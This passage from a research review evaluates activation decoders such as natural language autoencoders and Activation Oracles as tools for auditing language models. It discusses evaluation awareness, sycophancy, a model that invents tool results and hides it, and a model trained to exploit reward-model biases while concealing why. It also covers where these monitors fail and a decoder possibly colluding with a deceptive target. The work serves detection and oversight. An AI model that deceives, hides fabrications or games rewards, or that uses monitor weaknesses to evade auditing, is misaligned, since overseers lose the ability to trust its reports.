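Šekrst and Geld raise a similar doubt about evaluation awareness, in which a model suspects that it is being tested. NLA descriptions of Opus 4.6's activations indicated this suspicion in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never expressed it. When the researchers made test prompts more realistic, the rate fell or stayed the same. This is good evidence that the NLA detects something that differs between tests and real use. But Šekrst and Geld argue that a state encoding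 artificial-looking prompts or a benchmark's format would show the same pattern.

Šekrst and Geld argue convincingly about what a reconstruction score can guarantee, but they go too far in calling the score "completely insensitive" to the explanatory part of a description. They concede elsewhere that explanatory words can change the reconstruction. If an activation encodes a plan to end a line with "rabbit", for example, a sentence about that plan both identifies the activation and explains it. They also read too much into the deletion test. Because the rate of false claims stays flat, they conclude that training puts no pressure on accuracy. But deleting true claims hurts the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, which suggests that there is some pressure, even if it is too weak to lower that rate.

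Šekrst and Geld propose three conditions for accepting an explanation. Some of its predictions should be tested in a way that the NLA's training could not have adapted to. Reports should separate the words that identify a state from those that explain its role. The standard of evidence should rise with the harm an error could cause, and the error rate on checkable claims should be treated as a minimum estimate of the error rate on claims that can't be checked.

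### Finding the right conversation but not the right facts

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* complements this argument with an experiment. For each of two NLAs, a language model wrote short, true accounts of about 95 conversations. It then wrote up to eight false versions of each account by changing one or two facts, such as turning a "reality-shifting" adventure into a "time-traveling" one. A judge received an NLA's description and had to pick the true account. In an easier test, the alternatives were true accounts of other conversations.

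A judge can sometimes pick out the unedited account from its wording alone. The paper therefore measured a baseline by giving the judge a description of a different conversation, and reports the gain from the right description as a share of the gap between this baseline and a perfect score of 1. For Qwen, the judge scored 0.615 with the right description and 0.563 with the wrong one, a gain of 0.052 out of a possible 0.437, or 12%.

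| Judge's evidence | Gain when choosing between conversations | Gain when choosing between true and altered accounts |
|---|---|---|
| NLA description, Qwen2.5-7B | 73% | 12% |
| NLA description, Gemma-3-12B | 77% | 26% |
| Full transcript | 95% | 99.7% |

The descriptions usually contain enough to identify the conversation but not enough to tell which facts about it are true. The paper attributes this to training, which never requires the decoder to rule out a false account. The activations probably also lacked some of the necessary information. Each description came from one activation near the end of a conversation, and a linear probe on Qwen's activations had a gain of only 17% on the altered accounts. When an activation doesn't contain a fact, the NLA's error is inventing another in its place, not leaving the fact out.

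### Training the target model instead

Dingeto concludes that the remedy is to change the target model, so that its activations contain the facts an auditor will want to check. The method, called RECAP, adds small linear classifiers that read chosen facts from the activations while the target model trains:

total loss = language-modelling loss + w · classifier loss

The weight w sets how much the chosen facts matter. The classifiers learn from external labels, and because they train along with the model, they don't go out of date as fixed probes do. Dingeto also tried training the target to make its activations more like their reconstructions, but this removed information that probes could previously detect.

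RECAP worked almost perfectly on the synthetic stories. New NLAs trained on these target models stated the chosen facts correctly nearly every time. The facts were grounded under both the original and the independent reconstructor, and no private codes appeared in five runs. For Mia's story, the new description correctly named Mia, the forest and the compass, and altering any of them lowered the score by about 0.33. The description still included an invented ending, but the reconstruction didn't depend on it.

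The results were weaker on Pythia-160M, a small language model trained on real text. With RECAP, 44% of the chosen words stated by the NLA had occurred in the recent text, compared with 6% without it. The gap between grounded and true claims narrowed only from 0.42 to 0.33, so the reconstruction still depended on many false words. RECAP raised the model's prediction loss by 0.010 nats per token, which is equivalent to about a 1% fall in the typical probability of the correct token and is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

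RECAP also covers only the facts that someone chose in advance, and a developer has to keep applying it. When Dingeto continued training without the classifiers, most of the benefit disappeared within 250 steps, but applying them at every tenth step preserved much of it. A fact that can be read from an activation also may not affect the model's output. Replacing the activation that held the chosen words barely changed the model's behaviour, so an accurate description of those words would not have explained its output.

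## How to test a decoder before relying on it

Few people who use a decoder can retrain the target model. They usually have a decoder that someone else trained and a question with no known answer, such as whether the model suspected it was being tested. They can still try the decoder on questions whose answers they know. A good result shows only that the decoder can do that kind of task, so the choice of test depends on what they want to rely on the decoder for.

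### Scoring yes/no answers

Bauer and colleagues tested whether the original Activation Oracle could detect sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, from activations in the chain of thought. Its accuracy was 0.50, no better than chance, but its AUC was 0.83, meaning it ranked a randomly chosen sycophantic response above a randomly chosen non-sycophantic one 83% of the time.

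The two figures differ because the oracle tended to answer "No" to everything. A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and accuracy depends only on whether "Yes" or "No" has the higher logit. Suppose the "Yes" logit minus the "No" logit is −0.8 and −1.5 for two sycophantic responses, and −2.4 and −3.1 for two honest ones. The oracle answers "No" all four times and is right twice, but its AUC is 1 because both sycophantic responses score higher than both honest ones.

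To use that ranking, a user needs a cut-off, such as −2 in this example, and labelled examples to choose it. Someone with a single transcript and no labels gets only the answer "No". A high AUC also doesn't show whether the oracle decoded the target's state or recovered the text and based its answer on that.

Bauer and colleagues attribute earlier near-chance results on sycophancy largely to this bias towards "No". The bias can't be the whole explanation, because *Current activation oracles are hard to use* also reports an AUC of only 0.60, and the bias doesn't affect AUC. However, the test used just 10 prompts with a hint about the user's opinion and 10 without. If each prompt counts once, the standard error is about 0.13, so the result is compatible with both chance and an AUC of 0.83.

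A decoder's scores also depend on how the questions are worded. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reworded the questions for their own oracles, scores shifted by about 10% in either direction. Bauer and colleagues found that phrasing affected AUC much less than accuracy, as one would expect if a new wording raises or lowers every "Yes" logit by a similar amount.

The order of the options can also bias an answer. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) asks an oracle whether a model believes it is in evaluation or deployment, then repeats the question with the options reversed and averages the two logit differences. Suppose the activation favours "evaluation" by 0.4, and the oracle adds 1.0 to whichever option comes last. The difference is −0.6 when "deployment" is last and 1.4 when "evaluation" is last, and the average is 0.4, the correct value. Averaging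 doesn't remove a general preference for the word "evaluation", but asking the same question about ordinary conversations would reveal one.

### AObench and the failures behind it

Bauer and colleagues built AObench to measure the abilities an ideal oracle should have. Several of its eleven tests target weaknesses described in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*.

| Test | What the oracle has to do |
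|---|---|
| Activation sensitivity | Answer differently when the same tokens come from different contexts |
| Hallucination | Avoid inventing details about the model's reasoning |
| Missing information | Notice that a problem lacks a fact needed to solve it |
| Sycophancy | Detect sycophantic responses |
| Taboo | Name the secret word that a model avoids |
| PersonaQA | Answer questions about the system prompt in use |
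| MMLU prediction | Predict the answer a model would give if interrupted partway through its reasoning |
| Number prediction | Identify the numbers in an arithmetic equation |
| Vagueness | Describe the reasoning concretely enough that the description could be wrong |
| Domain confusion | Get the general subject right |
| Backtracking | Predict whether the model is about to revise its reasoning |

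Bauer and colleagues raised the average score from 0.244 to 0.435 with all their changes to the training recipe. But they call the gains in capability marginal and consider the oracle's greater ease of use the bigger improvement.

The activation sensitivity test is a fairly clean check that an oracle does more than recover the tokens at the positions it reads, since those tokens are identical across the inputs being compared. But the test only measures whether the oracle's answers differ, so they could still be wrong. An oracle could also pass by recovering earlier text, because attention carries information from that text into later activations.

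*Current activation oracles are hard to use* describes a stricter test on the same principle, using Qwen3-32B. Each of its 25 pairs of problems had a complete version and a version with a fact missing. For example, one version gave the length and width of a swimming pool, and the other gave only its floor area. The researchers gave the oracle activations from neutral phrases, such as "That means we only need to", that appeared in the model's responses to both versions. In 53 of 54 cases, the oracle gave the same verdict for both versions on whether information was missing. It never identified the missing fact, and it reported missing information for 59% of the complete problems.

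The oracle clearly failed as a detector here, but it may not have misread the activations. Bauer and colleagues describe these as problems where the target model doesn't recognise that a fact is missing. If so, its activations may not encode that information. A linear probe trained on the same activations would help show whether they do.

Other failures in the same work are harder to excuse:

- A judge rated 49.4% of 77 answers about a model's reasoning as vague or generic.
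- At about 2,300 points where a reasoning model changed course, roughly 10% of the oracle's explanations were correct and specific. Only about 5% remained after the researchers removed cases that a language model could answer from the preceding text.
- When asked to predict the results of arithmetic problems, the oracle kept answering 10 and 12, even when the correct result was 138 or −8,369.
- On topics that Qwen models censor, the oracle sometimes revealed more without any activations than with them, apparently because its training had weakened the censorship.

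The last result shows the value of an easy control, running the decoder with no activation. If the decoder still gives the same answer, that answer can't be evidence about the target. The oracle did better when the researchers pushed a model's activations slightly towards the concept of a pirate. It detected the change, while a language model that read the resulting text did not.

Bauer and colleagues call their benchmark, AObench, a work in progress. They warn that language-model judges rate open-ended answers inconsistently, several scores depend on the wording of the prompt, and text inversion is hard to rule out. They recommend reading a sample of every new oracle's answers as well as running the tests. The ranking of their training recipes was stable across repeated runs, so AObench is probably better for comparing recipes than for deciding whether an oracle is reliable enough to use.

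### Agreement among repeated answers

A user can't tell from an average score which answers to believe. One way to judge a particular answer is to ask the same question several times, with some randomness in the sampling, and accept the answer only if most of the samples agree.

Bauer and colleagues tried this on the secret-word test. Without a filter, the oracle was right 46.6% of the time. They then drew ten samples for each case and kept only the cases where at least eight agreed. This left 19.4% of the cases, and 94.3% of those answers were right. For every 1,000 cases, the numbers work out as follows:

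| | Correct | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | 183 | 11 | 194 |
| Discarded | 283 | 523 | 806 |
| All | 466 | 534 | 1,000 |

The filter removes 98% of the wrong answers, but also 61% of the correct ones. These percentages assume that the unfiltered accuracy is the share of cases the oracle would get right with one answer each. If the most common answer among ten samples is right more often than a single sample, the filter discards even more correct answers.

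The filter gives no answer in four out of five cases. That may be acceptable to an investigator who wants a few reliable leads, but it doesn't suit someone who needs to know whether a model has any secret at all. A lower threshold keeps more cases but also lets in more errors.

Agreement between samples also can't reveal an error that the decoder makes consistently. If a decoder gives a particular wrong answer 30% of the time, the chance that at least eight of ten samples repeat it is about 0.2%, but this rises to 93% if the decoder gives that answer 90% of the time. The oracle that kept answering 10 and 12 could have passed an agreement test on many arithmetic problems. The 94.3% figure therefore applies only to secret words, and a user would have to measure it again for any other kind of question.

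### Steering with an edited description

Researchers can test whether the reconstructor uses a claim by altering the claim and measuring how the reconstruction changes. To find out whether the target model uses the information, they have to change the target's activations and see whether its behaviour changes.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this with the couplet in which Claude Opus 4.6 was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit". They took the NLA's description of the activation at the end of the first line and changed everything related to the rhyme, turning "rabbit" into "mouse", "habit" into "house" and "carrots" into "cheese". The reconstructor R converted both descriptions into activations, and the difference between them gave a direction:

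Δ = R(edited description) − R(original description)

They then added this direction to the model's real activation at that one token:

h′ = h + α · ‖h‖ · Δ / ‖Δ‖

Subtracting one reconstruction from the other cancels any error that both contain. Adding the result to h, instead of replacing h with the edited reconstruction, preserves whatever the description left out. The number α sets the strength of the edit. At α = 0.5, the added vector is half as long as the activation.

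At that strength and above, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. But the method worked only about half the time, and some of the output was odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that the plan may have more influence at another layer, that it may be spread over several tokens, or that reconstruction may not fully preserve it. A failed edit is therefore only weak evidence that a description is false.

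An edit might succeed only because the edited description contains the word "mouse" and the added vector makes that word more likely, whether or not the model had a plan to change. Researchers could check by adding the same vector at an unrelated point in another poem. If "mouse" became just as common there, the experiment would provide little evidence of planning.

The experiment that changed "reward" to "penalty" avoids this problem, because the edit doesn't mention the odd numbers the model then produced. But the share of even numbers depended on the size of the promised reward and on details of the prompt, and the effect didn't seem to appear at all through Anthropic's public interface. The experiment is good evidence that this description captured something that influenced the model in one artificial setting.

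### Detecting a belief that nobody can observe

Some decoder outputs describe a model's beliefs, such as a suspicion that it is being evaluated. Researchers can't look up what the model believes, but they can change the situation in ways that should strengthen or weaken the belief and check whether the decoder's output changes to match.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the NLA for Opus 4.6 on 50 random tokens from each transcript. A language model graded the descriptions, and the researchers counted a transcript as showing evaluation awareness if at least one of its 50 descriptions did. Two of the researchers also graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the automatic grader on 97% of them.

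One test of the natural language autoencoder (NLA) compared 16 evaluations with transcripts of real use. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, the NLA indicated evaluation awareness on 16% of tests of destructive coding, 26% of problems from the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and under 1% of ordinary conversations. It flagged two of 50 transcripts from the coding tool Claude Code, both conversations about designing evaluations.

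The researchers made steering vectors by subtracting the model's activations on a matched control prompt from its activations on a prompt stating that it was being tested. Adding these vectors at every layer raised the measured awareness on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting them lowered it. The six included two tests of academic knowledge on which the model never voiced suspicion.

Claude rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more like real requests. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who had just analysed a compound in the lab. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same on all eleven, though several decreases were small enough to be noise.

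The steering result shows that the NLA can detect a representation of testing when the vectors add one directly to the activations it reads. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because detecting that representation isn't quite the same as detecting a belief. The other two manipulations don't have this weakness, but they are still open to Šekrst and Geld's objection that the NLA may be detecting a test's format. Because all three results agree, the measure probably tracks suspicion to some extent.

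None of this shows that the percentages are calibrated, meaning that 16% corresponds to any particular degree of belief. The rule that one description out of 50 is enough makes the result depend heavily on the number of tokens. If each description has an independent probability p of expressing awareness, the chance that at least one of n does so is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A rate of 16% with 50 tokens corresponds to a p of about 0.35% per token. With the same model and transcripts but 200 tokens, the rate would be 50%. The true increase would probably be smaller because neighbouring descriptions aren't independent, but there is still no correct number of tokens to use.

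Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accordingly recommend using the measure to compare evaluations or conditions, not to estimate how strongly a model believes something.

It would be simpler to ask the model afterwards whether the transcript came from an evaluation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prefer the NLA because a model that rereads the whole transcript may draw conclusions it hadn't reached at the time, and a deceptive model might lie. They haven't tested whether an NLA's explanations would remain accurate for a deceptive model.

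### An audit with and without the decoder

A decoder can be partly accurate and still add nothing to an investigation. To measure a decoder's practical value, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave an automated auditor a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to exploit reward-model biases. Its training data included a fictional Oxford study that listed 52 of these biases, and further training had taught the model to act on 47 of them while hiding the reason. For example, it put chocolate in recipes and avoided recommending that users see a doctor.

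The auditor was an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 that could talk to the model and use tools. It succeeded if it established in its report that the model knew it was exploiting documented biases. Without access to the training data, the auditor succeeded in 12% to 15% of runs with an NLA and in less than 3% without one, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the auditor requested a recipe, received one with chocolate, and found NLA descriptions that referred to adding chocolate as a known reward-model bias.

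The benefit depended on which data the auditor could search. The NLA also raised the success rate when the auditor could search all the training data. When the auditor could search only the pre-training documents, it often searched for "reward model" immediately and found the fictional study, so the NLA added nothing. The NLA mainly helped the auditor connect odd behaviours to a common cause, and didn't significantly increase the number of behaviours it found.

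A success rate of 12% to 15% is low for someone who can run only one audit. If runs were independent and each had a 13% chance of producing a correct report, ten runs would have a 75% chance of producing at least one. But the investigator would still have to recognise it among about nine wrong ones.

Two features of the experiment may have helped the NLA. The researchers adjusted the grading rules to give credit for evidence from the model's internals, after finding that the earlier rules undervalued it. They also initialized the NLA from the misaligned model, so the decoder's weights already contained knowledge of the fictional study. This is reasonable in an audit, since any auditor could do the same and knowledge in the weights is a legitimate finding, but it leaves open whether the information about the study came from the activations or from the decoder's weights. Running the same NLA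 on activations from an ordinary Haiku 3.5 would help to distinguish the two. If it described known reward-model biases there too, the descriptions would be coming from the decoder's weights.

Models with planted behaviours may also be unusually easy or hard to audit. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) found that the interpretability of such models depends strongly on how researchers trained them. In one of its tests, an investigator who doesn't know the planted behaviour has to identify it from an oracle's descriptions of how fine-tuning changed the activations. A decoder's success on one planted behaviour is therefore a single data point, and a convincing test would plant the same behaviour in several ways. Decoders also have an advantage when the planted content isn't in the prompt, but Karvonen and colleagues found no comparable benefit for natural behaviours.

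### Explaining mistakes and catching fabrications

Bazzani and Mossing designed two tests that come closer to an auditor's ordinary work. In the hint-influence test, a black square marks the right option in 30 questions and a wrong option in the last. Qwen3-8B answers the last question five times with the square and five times without it. The square influenced the model if the model picks the marked option with the square but answers correctly without it, and did not if the model gives the same wrong answer either way. Bazzani and Mossing drop questions on which fewer than four of the five answers agree.

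This leaves 438 cases of each kind, matched for difficulty. A judge reads the NLA's description of the activation at the last square and estimates the probability that the square caused the mistake. The score is the AUC of these estimates. An earlier version of the task by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues only required the description to show whether the squares marked correct answers. That is a fact about the text, but whether the square caused the mistake depends on what the model would have done without it.

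The judge also sees 48 other descriptions with the right answers. It can learn from these examples what to look for, but it may also pick up a superficial pattern, such as a topic on which Qwen often follows hints. A good score would then show that the descriptions help predict influence, but not that they explain it. Scores on this test stayed flat after the first part of training, and none of the changes to the NLA recipe affected them.

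The fabrication test starts with 62 of the clerical tasks with broken tools and keeps those where Qwen reliably invents a result and hides that it did. The researchers sample 48 descriptions of the invented passage, and a judge rates each one from 0 to 10 on how clearly it indicates a fabrication, with 7 or more counting as a detection. Phrases like "mock license records" would count, although the model might also represent the records as mock because the whole scenario is artificial.

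The false-positive rate was about 1% on transcripts without a fabrication. That is low enough for investigating a few suspicious transcripts, but not for routine monitoring. Suppose one transcript in 1,000 contains a fabrication, and a monitor catches half of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. In 100,000 transcripts, it would flag 50 transcripts with fabrications and 999 without, so about 95% of its alarms would be false. Results also differed widely between training runs, so a user who tests one NLA can't assume that another trained with the same recipe will do as well.

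### Comparison with linear probes

Even the oracles that Bauer and colleagues trained on narrow tasks never clearly beat linear probes, so for a fixed question with labelled examples, the main difference between a decoder and a probe is how much computation each needs. If a model's activations have 4,096 numbers, a probe needs about 8,000 arithmetic operations per activation. A decoder with 8 billion parameters needs roughly 16 billion operations for each token it writes, so a 500-token description takes about a billion times as much computation as a probe's score.

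*Telling FIBS* (2026) compares a probe with an Activation Oracle on models that deny having a hidden goal. The researchers remove the model's chain of thought, add the question "Did you respond truthfully?" and fill in the answer "Yes", which is a lie here. Both decoders read the resulting activations. The researchers consider the oracle much more expressive, but they use probes for the rest of their work, partly because of the cost. They also worry that an oracle shares so much with the model it reads that the two might collude, for instance if the oracle inherited a tendency to conceal what the model conceals.

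Fraser-Taliente and colleagues are more optimistic, because training rewards an NLA for conveying everything in the activation, including what the target would withhold. The weakened censorship in the Qwen oracle also shows that a decoder does not always withhold what its target does. But neither point shows how a decoder would behave if it were a copy of a model that had learned to deceive its overseers. Researchers could test this by training such a model, building a decoder from it, and checking whether the decoder omits facts that a probe can find.

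Researchers must decide what to look for before they train a probe, so a decoder is most useful when they don't yet know. When an early version of Opus 4.6 answered English messages in Russian, NLA descriptions indicated that the model represented the user as a Russian speaker long before it switched languages. This led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to training examples that paired translated prompts with untranslated replies. They doubt they would have thought to ask the right question beforehand. Finding the faulty data, rather than reading the descriptions, confirmed the explanation.

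Tools that read activations are increasingly needed because newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. Anthropic's interpretability team therefore considers it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect activations directly.
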